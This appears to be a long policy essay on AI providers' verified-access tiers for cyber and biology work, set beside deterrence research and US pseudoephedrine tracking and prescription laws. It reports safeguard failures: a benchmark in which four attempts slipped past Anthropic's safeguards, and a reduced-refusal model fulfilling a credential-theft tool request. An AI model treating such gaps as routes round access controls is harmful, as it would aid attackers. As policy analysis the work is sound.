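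Passing a check does not help much if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Blue removed the external filters, but the model still declined such requests because OpenAI had trained it to. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available only through Red and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The previous cyber model had completed 57.3%, and security researchers who used it had complained about persistent refusals. One example prompt, which only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled, asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Both penetration testers and thieves could use such a tool.

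The test covers the work Red was designed for, so it understates how useful Blue is to most defenders. But it shows that a provider may need two models as well as two categories of user.

By the end of November, a verified user's access also depended on how new the model was. OpenAI lists the following arrangements in its guide to Daybreak.

| Models | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
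| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users inside an organisation approved for Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

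In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals. Three months later individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had access to Red as an exception. An independent researcher therefore has no regular way to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model.

A large contract does not guarantee approval. Approved customers may not resell their access, pass it on or build it into a product for others. This partly solves the problem that a provider's log may identify only a reseller. Companies that want to serve outside customers must use a separate partner programme.

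OpenAI has also tried to stop people from using someone else's verified account. Since 1 September individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that stays on a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members without one can still use ChatGPT but return to standard access. An attacker can trick someone into revealing a password much more easily than he can copy such a passkey, but its owner can still lend or sell it.

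OpenAI's programme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is much narrower. As of June, it was open only to select institutions with service agreements, which had to ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI looks at applicants' biosafety, security and what they intend to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the system still blocks anything associated with weapons.

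### What the rules have in common

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tiers | Defense, Red Team and Specialized | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| What a higher tier adds | Riskier work on the same models | Reduced refusals on newer models, and special cyber models |
| Open to individuals | Defense only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| Protection against stolen accounts | Multi-factor login, with stricter rules from 15 December | Hardware-backed passkeys for individuals |
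| Data retention | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption | Zero data retention not included, and arranged separately |
| Serving outside customers | Separate approval, and customers never direct the model | Banned, except through a partner programme |
| Biology | Separate verification for vetted organisations | Select institutions with service agreements |

Both companies trust a verified user only for particular kinds of work. Approval for security work does not change Anthropic's biology safeguards, and even a government team must apply for the tier that fits its work. This limits the damage if someone passes a check under false pretences, but a scientist who studies both toxins and the software that controls laboratory equipment needs two approvals.

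Both companies also refuse some requests no matter who asks. The earlier argument for refusing applies to biological weapons and extortion, but less clearly to denial-of-service attacks, because businesses have a legitimate reason to test whether their own systems would survive one. Under Anthropic's rule, those businesses have to look for other tools, so verifying users does not entirely prevent over-refusal.

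When a request is allowed for some users but not others, the companies now decide based on who is asking, what kind of work it is and which model will answer. Wybitul's scheme is simpler, because its check depends mainly on the content, and it would give a verified virologist the same answer from any model. OpenAI doesn't give Blue users its newest general models, even for work that Blue permits on older ones, presumably because a more capable model provides more uplift on the same request.

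### What the companies have published about results

The available figures mostly count the organisations given access and the vulnerabilities they found. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its data come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

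These are large benefits to weigh against the harm of refusing, but the figures do not show how many of the flaws the partners would have found without Mythos, or how many they have fixed. Anthropic (2026) itself said in October that the discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Wrongful blocks continue after approval, though how often is unclear. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still stop work their tier allows. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI tells users who get unexpected safety messages to check first that they are in the approved workspace. Some of these blocks may come from text the user didn't write. As van de Meer points out, Anthropic's classifiers also scan files, search results and whatever else the model takes in. This could affect security analysts, whose files often contain malicious code.

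Anthropic has tested its tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Pogorelec reports that the safeguards stopped Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 attempts by a user without special access. With Defense Access, the safeguards stopped it at some point in 46 attempts, and it succeeded in the other four. The 46 blocks may have been correct, because Defense Access does not cover simulated attacks. The four successes are more worrying, because they suggest that a malicious user who passed the easiest check could sometimes complete an attack that the tier was not meant to allow.

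The companies' help pages for these programmes give no figures for how many people have applied, how many were turned away, how often approved users are wrongly blocked in real work, or how many have misused their access. The closest to an applicant count is Anthropic's remark that demand is slowing its Red Team reviews. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate the earlier model's q, the share of honest users who never get through, or d, the share of malicious users who stay away. A count of banned accounts would help somewhat, but it would miss misuse the company failed to notice.

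### Independents, small firms and poorer countries

The strongest access goes to people who work for established organisations. A self-employed penetration tester can get Defense Access from Anthropic and Blue from OpenAI as an individual, but neither covers the simulated attacks on clients' systems that she is paid to carry out.

She could apply for Red Team Access as a firm. Anthropic's route for smaller firms requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, a recent report or client reference, and at least two testers with professional certificates. A one-person firm cannot meet the last condition. It could still qualify with a recent CVE credit or an accreditation in its own name, but not every competent tester has either. Since she works for clients, she would also need further approval to use Claude on their behalf.

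One reason to prefer organisations is that an employer can check someone's background, control the devices they use and answer questions if something goes wrong. Requiring a year's trading history also makes it harder to set up a shell company just to get access. However, a foreign intelligence service could run a real testing firm for a year more easily than many independent researchers could. The requirements therefore keep out amateurs, whether well-meaning or malicious, better than they keep out the best-resourced attackers.

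Axios describes the result as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Those companies also sell the tools, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

Researchers in poorer countries may find it easier to prove who they are than to meet the other requirements. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards, which people can get in most countries. But individuals also need a paid plan, and OpenAI's members need a hardware key. Professional certificates, security audits and accreditations cost much more, and a small firm in Nairobi has to compete for them with firms that charge London prices. The 150 organisations that joined the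 Mythos programme in June came from only 15 countries. Specialized Access adds a political obstacle, because a power company in any country has to satisfy a review that involves the US government.

Besides manual approval, Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic's Defense Access without a professional certificate, using an ordinary identity document and a description of her work. Pogorelec notes that a record of reporting vulnerabilities may count in her favour. Building such a record takes time and skill but no money. OpenAI's biology programme, by contrast, had no route for individuals in June.

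A provider can also give people a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can direct the model themselves. In August the company let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. In October it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

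For the maintainer, a free scan may be better than trusted access. It gives her the list of flaws she wanted. If the results go only to people who control the project, the intruder gets nothing, even though he has the same code and could have passed an identity check. The scan does not help the self-employed tester, who has to show a client how far an attacker could get. No equivalent exists for a virologist whose next question depends on the last answer.

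## Does the prospect of being identified deter people?

The earlier model used an illustrative value of one half for d, the share of malicious users who stay away from a service that can identify them. Criminologists and economists have studied how offenders respond when they become more likely to get caught, including in online experiments.

### Certainty and severity

*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research, concludes that the probability of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Cesare Beccaria made a similar but broader claim in the eighteenth century about the certainty of punishment. Punishment requires the police to catch an offender, prosecutors to charge him and a court to convict him. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first step, which is also the one that a record of who asked is most likely to change.

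Harsher penalties have often made little difference. In Florida, offending hardly falls at 18, when people start being tried as adults and penalties rise sharply. In a survey of young American men, those who had reached adulthood thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. Much longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect either. But under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with only one such conviction. Even so, the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

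The evidence on policing is more consistent. Crime fell around the National Mall in Washington when terrorism alerts brought in an estimated 50% more police. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin also describes how robberies rose sharply, while fraud changed less, after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. Misusing an AI system is more like fraud than robbery, since a passing officer would not see it.

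Getting caught also has to have consequences. In another randomised trial, the threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines. Arrest can hurt someone before a court acts, because family, friends and employers may find out. Losing an anonymous account harms an intruder much less.

Nagin's work on policing is less encouraging for logging. Nagin considers patrols, which can put people off before they commit a crime, the main source of deterrence from policing. He finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards, as detectives do, prevents crime other than by keeping those offenders locked up. Checking a log after an attack is closer to detective work, while interrupting a suspicious session is closer to a patrol. A provider may therefore deter more people by reacting quickly and visibly than by keeping its logs for longer.

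### Why perceived risk matters more than actual risk

An intruder cannot know his chance of getting caught, so he acts on his own estimate. A notice that the provider records all requests might deter him even if nobody read the records, at least until he found that out. The Office of Justice Programs' *Five Things About Deterrence* similarly says that police deter crime when they strengthen offenders' belief that they will be caught. It also says that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. Most users probably know little about a provider's retention policy either, unless the provider tells them at the right moment.

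Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that people's estimates of the risk of punishment often but not always affect how frequently they break rules. He ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, then its speed, then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, since someone who expects to go to prison may prefer to get it over with.

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* quotes Nagin's conclusion that deterrent effects range "from none to seemingly very large". A provider therefore needs evidence from situations that resemble its own.

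### The Danish DNA database

A DNA database is similar to identity binding in that it makes it easier to link a crime to a person but doesn't block anyone from committing one. Anker, Doleac and Landersø used a change in Danish law to measure how people respond, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*.

Denmark started its DNA database in 2000. At first it covered only suspects in the most serious crimes, and only when their DNA was essential to the investigation. In May 2005 a new law let police add anyone charged with burglary or any other offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged men who were in the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October.

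Whether police took a man's DNA therefore depended a lot on when they happened to charge him. Anker and colleagues compared men charged in the two years before the change with men charged in the two years after, leaving out the summer of 2005, when police were still putting the new rules into practice. Their data cover 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 and 66,911 charges. Judging by the men's backgrounds and criminal records, the two groups were about equally likely to reoffend.

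| Time since the charge | Reconvicted before the reform | Reduction due to registration |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 15.3% | 6.5 percentage points (42%) |
| Two years | 29.8% | 7.5 percentage points (25%) |
| Three years | 37.5% | 4.7 percentage points (13%), marginally significant |

Registering men's DNA reduced reconviction within a year by 71% among first-time offenders and by 30% among those with earlier charges. The effect had shrunk by the third year. Part of the decline may come from the study's method, because police later took DNA from many of the unregistered men who reoffended, which made the two groups more alike.

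Convictions are an awkward measure of deterrence because a DNA database also helps police solve crimes, so the number of convictions might not change even if registered men committed fewer crimes. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at how soon after each crime police charged someone. The laboratory usually took about four weeks to process a sample, so a database match could not explain a charge within three weeks. Convictions from these quick charges fell by 43% in the first year, which indicates that the men were committing fewer crimes.

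From the difference between quick and slow charges, the researchers could also estimate how strongly crime responds to the chance of getting caught. They express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% rise in the probability of detection:

ε = p × Δ / δ

Here p is the share of crimes that police solve without the database (0.399), Δ is the change in crimes per man over three years (−0.523), and δ is the number of extra crimes per man that police solve because of the database (0.077). By this measure, the chance of getting caught rose by about 12% and the number of crimes fell by about 32%, which gives an elasticity of about −2.7.

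Anker and colleagues think it unlikely that the men committed just as many crimes but learned to leave less DNA behind, since people shed skin cells constantly and offenders often fail even to avoid leaving fingerprints. Two other findings suggest a real change in behaviour. Reported burglaries across Denmark fell by 5–10% after the reform, and registered men under 24 spent more time in education.

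### DNA databases in the United States

In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, Doleac (2016) studied seven US states that expanded their databases, comparing men released from prison in the year before each expansion with men released in the year after. The requirement to give a DNA sample reduced reconviction within five years by 17% among serious violent offenders and by 6% among serious property offenders, but the result for property offenders was only marginally significant and weakened when she adjusted for the month of release.

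Doleac could not separate deterrence from detection, though the later Danish study did. Because better detection adds convictions, her figures probably understate how much crime the databases deterred. The effects were clearer after five years than after three, and she suggests that offenders may have needed time to learn what DNA evidence could do. The men in the Danish study, however, responded within a year.

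She also estimated the effect on crime rates in each state. The growth of the average database between 2000 and 2010 reduced violent crime by 7% to 45% and property crime by 5% to 35%. These ranges are wide, but DNA profiling cost under $600 per serious crime prevented, compared with about $7,600 for longer sentences, not counting any loss of privacy.

Records that anyone can read seem to work less well than DNA databases, which neighbours and employers cannot search. Doleac cites three studies in which sex offender registries did not reduce reoffending among the people listed, possibly because the stigma made it harder for them to return to ordinary life. This is one reason for a provider to keep its users' identities confidential unless investigators need them.

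### Warnings on hacked computers

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes three randomised trials that are closer to the case of the intruder. Researchers at a large American university set up decoy computers that were easy to break into, some of which displayed a banner when an intruder got in. In one trial, the banner said that the system was under continuous surveillance and that all activity was being recorded. In the other two, a longer banner added that the university might pass evidence of crimes to the police.

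| Trial | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April to May 2011 | 86 computers, 971 intrusions | Shorter intrusions, but no fewer of them, and no more that ended at once |
| October 2011 to April 2012 | 221 computers on which intruders typed commands, 553 intrusions | No significant effect on looking through the system or changing who could use its files |
| April to November 2013 | 660 computers, 2,942 intrusions | No significant effect on typing commands or on coming back |

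CrimeSolutions rates the banners as ineffective. Maimon, Alper and colleagues, who ran the earliest trial, also report a second experiment with 3,768 intrusions in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). In that experiment, the banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with high bandwidth. A fast connection is useful for attacking other computers, so intruders may have been more willing to take risks when they had more to gain.

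The banners warned intruders that someone was recording what they did, but gave them little reason to think that anyone knew who they were, because they had broken in with guessed passwords, possibly from another country. Some of the intrusions may also have been automated, and a script would ignore a warning. An intruder who uses an AI system through an account in a false name has similarly little reason to think that anyone knows who they are.

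### Warnings to people looking for illegal images

Warnings have worked better on ordinary internet users who had taken less trouble to hide. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, tested warnings in Australia with a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. They used such pornography as a stand-in for images of child abuse for legal and ethical reasons. They advertised the website on a bodybuilding site they had also set up, and randomly assigned 419 people who clicked on the advertisement to see one of four warnings or no warning.

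| Warning | People | Left without trying to enter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 27% |
| Possible harm to viewers, or to the women shown | 139, in two groups | At least 38% |
| Police may use IP addresses to track users | 81 | About 49% |
| Viewing the material may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 52% |

The warning about IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, is the closest to a provider telling users that it can trace them. It raised the odds of leaving by a factor of 2.64, and about 49% of the group that saw it left. The warnings about harm also put some people off, even though they did not mention police, so part of the IP warning's effect probably came from interrupting people and making them think, rather than from fear of being traced.

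In a second trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), a fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of the men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter. The share fell to 43% among men who saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and to 38% among those who saw the same warning with an animation. The animation showed a man uploading an image and then being arrested, according to CrimeSolutions, which rates these warnings as effective.

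Both trials measured a single click. The researchers did not follow the men afterwards, so some may have gone straight to another site or come back the next day. Larger studies of real services have run longer but show cause and effect less clearly.

From February 2021 Pornhub showed a warning to British users whose searches suggested an interest in child abuse images, and a year later it added a chatbot that offered help. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues report about 4.4 million warnings by August 2023 and a statistically significant fall in such searches during the project. They had no data from before the warnings began, so they could not compare searches with and without warnings. In his slides, *reThink Chatbot*, Scanlan notes that the effect diminished over time and suggests changing the warning page.

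Since 2013, Google has shown a message above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material. In most countries, the old message focused on how to report illegal material. In February 2025, Google replaced it in 11 regions with one about the consequences of looking for such images and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of search sessions from about three weeks before the change to 14 weeks after it. Compared with the old message, the new one reduced further searches for such material in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. The study did not measure how many people either message deters compared with no message. Several of the researchers work for Google.

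A much larger fall followed the first measures in 2013, when Google and Microsoft removed images from their results, filtered searches and added warnings. The Independent reported on a study that found a 67% drop in these searches, while Yandex, a search engine that took no such steps, saw no drop. Because the companies blocked the material and warned users at about the same time, most of the drop cannot be credited to fear of being caught. People may have stopped searching because they no longer found anything.

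### Who is least likely to be deterred

People just starting to look for something illegal seem the easiest to deter. Umbach and colleagues cite a review that found warnings particularly effective for people at risk of offending or in the early stages of it. Registration in Denmark likewise had the largest proportional effect on first-time offenders. A curious student who asks an AI system how to get into someone else's account may well stop if the provider asks for his passport, but more committed offenders have better reasons to carry on.

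A hacker employed by a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from the courts of the country he attacks. His employer may give him a false identity, and his colleagues will approve of his work, so he also escapes the usual social consequences of an arrest. His employer may still worry about revealing its plans to an American company, and that could keep some state hackers away from monitored services. According to START, a research consortium on terrorism, Maimon thinks the banner experiments apply to most computers but not to the networks of governments and financial institutions, which more sophisticated hackers tend to attack.

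Ordinary criminals may have just as little to fear from the courts if they live in a country that will not investigate or extradite them. The provider can still close their accounts, which may matter to them if a new verified identity is expensive.

A terrorist who expects to die in his attack may still fear failure, so he may avoid asking an AI for help if he believes the provider will report him before he is ready. A log that investigators read after his death would not deter him.

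Other people go ahead because they underestimate the risk. In interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most of the offenders said they had never come across a warning online. Those who had seen one closed the page, went back or ignored it. This sample makes warnings look less effective than they are, because it leaves out anyone a warning had stopped. Still, someone who has ignored several warnings without consequences may conclude that nobody is watching.

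### How far the evidence applies to AI

The Danish study is the best evidence that people commit fewer crimes when they become easier to identify. But the men in it were already known to the police, and the registered men knew the police had taken their DNA. Anker and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to the whole population. Someone who misuses an AI system may have no criminal record and may never have thought about what records the provider keeps.

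It is also harder to avoid leaving DNA than to avoid an AI provider's log. A burglar whose DNA is on file leaves traces of it at any house he enters, and the householder will usually call the police. A hacker can avoid the log by using a different AI system, and the company he breaks into may never suspect that he used one.

For this reason, a provider should not apply the Danish elasticity to its own users. Suppose that logging raises an intruder's chance of getting caught from 1% to 1.2%. That is a 20% increase, so an elasticity of −2.7 would predict roughly half as much crime. But the intruder would hardly notice a difference of one in 500.

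An identity check with a live selfie is the method providers use that is most like giving a DNA sample, because the user hands over something personal and knows that the provider can link it to what he does later. A sentence in the terms of service about logging is more like the banner on a hacked computer, except that fewer people will read it. A provider that wants to deter people should therefore tell them, when they ask for something sensitive, that it knows who they are and may report serious misuse.

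These studies give a rough range for d in the earlier model. The table keeps the model's other starting values, including the assumption that the provider stops 40% of malicious users who are not deterred.

| Share of malicious users who stay away (d) | Basis | Value of a traced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Banners did not reduce the number of intrusions | +1.2 |
| 0.3 | Warnings reduced attempts to enter the fake sites by about 30% | +3.0 |
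| 0.42 | DNA registration reduced reconviction by 42% in the first year | +3.7 |
| 0.5 | The earlier illustration | +4.2 |

The deterrence rate of one half used earlier is higher than any of these results. Even if nobody is deterred, a traced answer is still worth more than a perfect refusal, which is worth 0, but this depends on the provider's monitoring. If the provider stopped only 5% of the malicious users who weren't deterred, at least 24% of all malicious users would have to be deterred for tracing to do better than a perfect refusal. The warnings and the DNA registers had effects that large, but the banners did not.

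Deterrence helps much less when the possible harm is ten times larger. Even if it kept 30% of malicious users away, the provider would have to stop about 90% of the others to match a perfect refusal, only slightly less than the 93% required if nobody were deterred. And deterrence would probably keep away fewer than 30% of the states and terrorists who might want biological weapons.

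## What happened when other dangerous goods were logged instead of restricted?

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose and is the main ingredient in home-made methamphetamine. When a customer with a cold and a customer who makes methamphetamine each ask for a box of cold tablets, the pharmacist is in much the same position as an AI provider with the maintainer and the intruder. In the 2000s, most US states let pharmacists sell the tablets if they recorded buyers' names, while two states required a prescription. Police counted the illegal laboratories they found, so researchers could compare the two policies.

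### Two ways to control a cold medicine

In 2004 Oklahoma made pharmacists keep pseudoephedrine tablets behind the counter, ask for photo ID and write down every sale. More than 30 other states soon passed similar laws, and in 2006 a federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. But a customer who reached the limit at one pharmacy could buy more at another, because the pharmacies couldn't see each other's logbooks.

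Electronic tracking closed that gap. The pharmacist enters the customer's ID in a shared database, which adds up purchases at every participating shop and warns the pharmacist if a sale would exceed the limit. Most states that track sales this way use the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the drug's manufacturers pay for. Police can search it or ask for an alert when a particular person buys the drug.

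Oregon (from July 2006), Mississippi (from July 2010) and 63 cities and counties in Missouri instead required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. A phone call to a doctor could be enough to get one, and there was no fixed limit on the amount. This is closer to trusted access than to refusal, since a professional judges whether the customer needs the medicine. Refusing everyone would correspond to a ban, which Mexico introduced in 2008 (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse*, 2016).

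### Tracking enforced the limits, but labs came back

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the two systems in *Drug Control* (2013). The table combines figures from that report with later ones from Freeman and colleagues. A lab incident can be a working laboratory, a dump site, or a seizure of chemicals or glassware.

| Year | All states | Kentucky (tracking from 2008) | Tennessee (tracking from 2006) | Oregon (prescription from 2006) | Mississippi (prescription from 2010) |
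|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 24,155 | 622 | 2,369 | 632 | 561 |
| 2007 | 6,951 | 310 | 603 | 43 | 182 |
| 2010 | 15,314 | 1,359 | 2,153 | 21 | 937 |
| 2011 | 13,530 | 1,758 | 2,326 | 11 | 321 |
| 2014 | 9,338 | 468 | 961 | 7 | 2 |

Officials credited the first sales limits with most of the fall in lab incidents up to 2007. Incidents then more than doubled by 2010, and rose even in the states that had tracked sales longest. The 2011 figures are probably too low, because federal money for cleaning up labs was unavailable for much of that year and police had less reason to report the labs they found.

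Tracking enforced the limits. In 2011 NPLEx blocked 435,406 purchases in 11 states, nearly 3% of all attempts, which stopped the sale of about 1.1 tonnes of pseudoephedrine. Methamphetamine producers got around it by "smurfing", which means recruiting many people, including relatives, students, pensioners and homeless people, to buy the legal amount each. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. A producer who wants Q grams in a month, with a limit of L grams per person, needs Q/L identities, none of which has to exceed the limit.

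One person can also buy under several identities. In 2012, police in Tennessee stopped a car and uncovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to collect over 664 grams in nine months. The system had blocked only one of their purchases, of 2.4 grams.

Along with smurfing, a simpler production method contributed to the increase. It needed less pseudoephedrine, and it spread from about 2007 and let users supply themselves. Some of the increase would therefore have happened under any system that still let people buy a few boxes.

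Investigators still found the records useful. One Tennessee task force put an alert on a man with a history of methamphetamine offences, received an email when he next made a purchase, and found that he had sold the pseudoephedrine tablets to a producer in Mississippi. Other officers used the records mainly after they had found a lab, to estimate how much pseudoephedrine it had used. False IDs made the records less convincing in court, and prosecutors increasingly wanted eyewitnesses as well.

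Officers in Indiana and Tennessee also told GAO that blocking sales had made their work harder. Their earlier systems let people exceed the purchase limit and reported them, which gave police an offence to investigate and sometimes grounds for a search warrant. A blocked buyer leaves without committing that offence. An AI provider that detects a suspicious request faces the same choice, since refusing it may also leave nothing further to investigate.

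### Did prescriptions do better?

GAO estimated the effect of Oregon's law with a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

GAO measured the change in the logarithm of lab incidents per 100,000 people, then subtracted the change in other states to try to remove whatever would have happened without the law. It also adjusted for factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. It concluded that the law had reduced incidents by more than 90%, with a main estimate of 97%.

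That estimate is hard to accept at face value. Oregon's incidents had already fallen 63% in the year before the law. They fell another 95% from 2005 to 2011, but they also fell 94% in Washington, which did not require prescriptions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, used a similar comparison from the Cascade Policy Institute to argue that the law did not work. GAO's second analysis, which compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states, also suggested a reduction, but the mix matched Oregon too poorly before 2006 to show its size.

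Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues (2012), in *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only*, found that requiring a prescription had no significant effect in Oregon, because so few labs were left to remove. In Mississippi, which still had many labs, they found a drop of about 50% that nearby states did not share. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, later estimated that Mississippi's law had removed 77% of small labs, or 2,637 in two years.

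Mississippi is therefore the better evidence for requiring prescriptions, although incidents also fell sharply in some neighbouring states. Louisiana tracked sales without requiring prescriptions, and its incidents fell from 218 in 2010 to 11 in 2014. A consultancy's report, *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi*, advised against drafting a model law for other states until someone had established what caused the declines.

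People could also avoid prescription requirements by crossing state lines. People with Mississippi IDs made over 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states that tracked sales. Some may only have wanted to treat a cold, but police found that smurfing groups had moved across the border. Arkansas and Alabama responded by requiring prescriptions from Mississippi residents too.

### What patients lost

In Mississippi, sales and prescriptions together fell 74%, from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales had been to labs, but GAO could not tell how many. If all of them had been to honest patients, the loss would be far worse than the earlier model's assumption that a fifth of honest users never get through verification. Sales of phenylephrine, the main substitute, did not rise, so many of the missing customers either had not been treating colds or went without. Advisers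 to the US drug regulator concluded in 2023 that phenylephrine does not work as a decongestant when swallowed.

The manufacturers objected strongly to requiring prescriptions. According to The Tan Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013), a study backed by their trade association, CHPA, predicted that a prescription rule would stop about 60 million people from seeking treatment and cost states $219.2 million in tax revenue over ten years. Freeman and colleagues warn that similar industry-funded estimates come with little explanation of how they were calculated, and that the association also pays for NPLEx. GAO heard of few complaints from patients in either state, and doctors' associations reported no great increase in work. But nobody had surveyed patients after the laws took effect, and uninsured people who gave up on getting a prescription may never have complained.

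### When tracking began to work

Tracking looks more effective in the later figures than it did in GAO's report. In July 2012, Kentucky began limiting each customer to 24 grams a year without a prescription, and its incidents fell by 52% between 2012 and 2013. Tennessee set a limit of 28.8 grams in 2014, and its incidents fell by 43% between 2013 and 2014. Indiana set its limit at 61.2 grams, and its incidents rose slightly in the first year.

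A lower limit makes smurfing harder because each buyer can supply less. The federal limit allows one person about 110 grams a year, so a producer needs more than four times as many buyers to get the same amount under Kentucky's limit of 24 grams. Most people with an occasional cold buy far less than that. The evidence is only a comparison of yearly counts, though, so it cannot rule out other causes.

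Arkansas had tracked sales since 2006, but its labs multiplied. In 2011 it began requiring pharmacists to decide whether each customer had a genuine medical need. Sales fell from 975,060 in 2009 to 120,435 in 2014, and lab incidents fell from 824 in 2010 to 43 in 2014. The pharmacists did roughly what doctors do in states that require a prescription, but customers didn't need an appointment. Freeman and colleagues conclude that any policy that greatly reduces sales is likely to reduce small labs. They prefer strict annual limits or pharmacists' checks to prescriptions because patients lose less.

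None of these policies did much to curb methamphetamine. Mexican organisations supplied about 80% of the methamphetamine in the United States at the time of GAO's report, and the 2015 study of Mississippi found no sign that the law had raised the drug's price. Both states that required prescriptions eventually dropped the requirement. KOIN, a Portland television station, reported that Oregon would replace prescriptions with photo ID from January 2022, and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *HB 2648* also requires pharmacists to record sales electronically. Mississippi changed its law at the same time, and one of its senators told AP that drug agents were seeing more methamphetamine from abroad. The Mississippi Board of Pharmacy (2023) lists a purchase limit of 7.2 grams in 30 days and gives police immediate access to the records.

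CHPA (2021) presented Oregon's change from prescriptions to tracking as a victory for affordable medicine. The change does not show that tracking had been the better policy in 2006, because by 2021 there were few local labs left for the prescription rule to prevent, while patients still bore its cost.

### Project STOP in Australia

Queensland introduced a similar database, Project STOP, in November 2005. If a customer has bought pseudoephedrine recently, the pharmacist sees up to 100 days of purchases and decides whether to sell. A pharmacist who is afraid of the customer can instead make a "safety sale", handing over the box and recording the suspicion.

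Ferris, Devaney and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion to clandestine laboratories*, examined eight years of these records. The number of people who bought at least 21 times in a year fell from 648 in 2010 to 461 in 2013. But lab detections rose sharply from July 2008, just after 90% of pharmacies had joined, and then levelled off. Producers may have brought pseudoephedrine from other states or switched to methods that didn't need it. Police had also improved their training, and labs had become smaller and more numerous, so the count could rise even if total production did not.

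The police were missing many of the buyers they wanted. Their automatic flag picked out 1,289 people over the eight years, while the researchers counted 3,149 people with 21 or more purchases in a year, though some were counted more than once. Ferris and colleagues suspect that some buyers timed their purchases to stay under the threshold.

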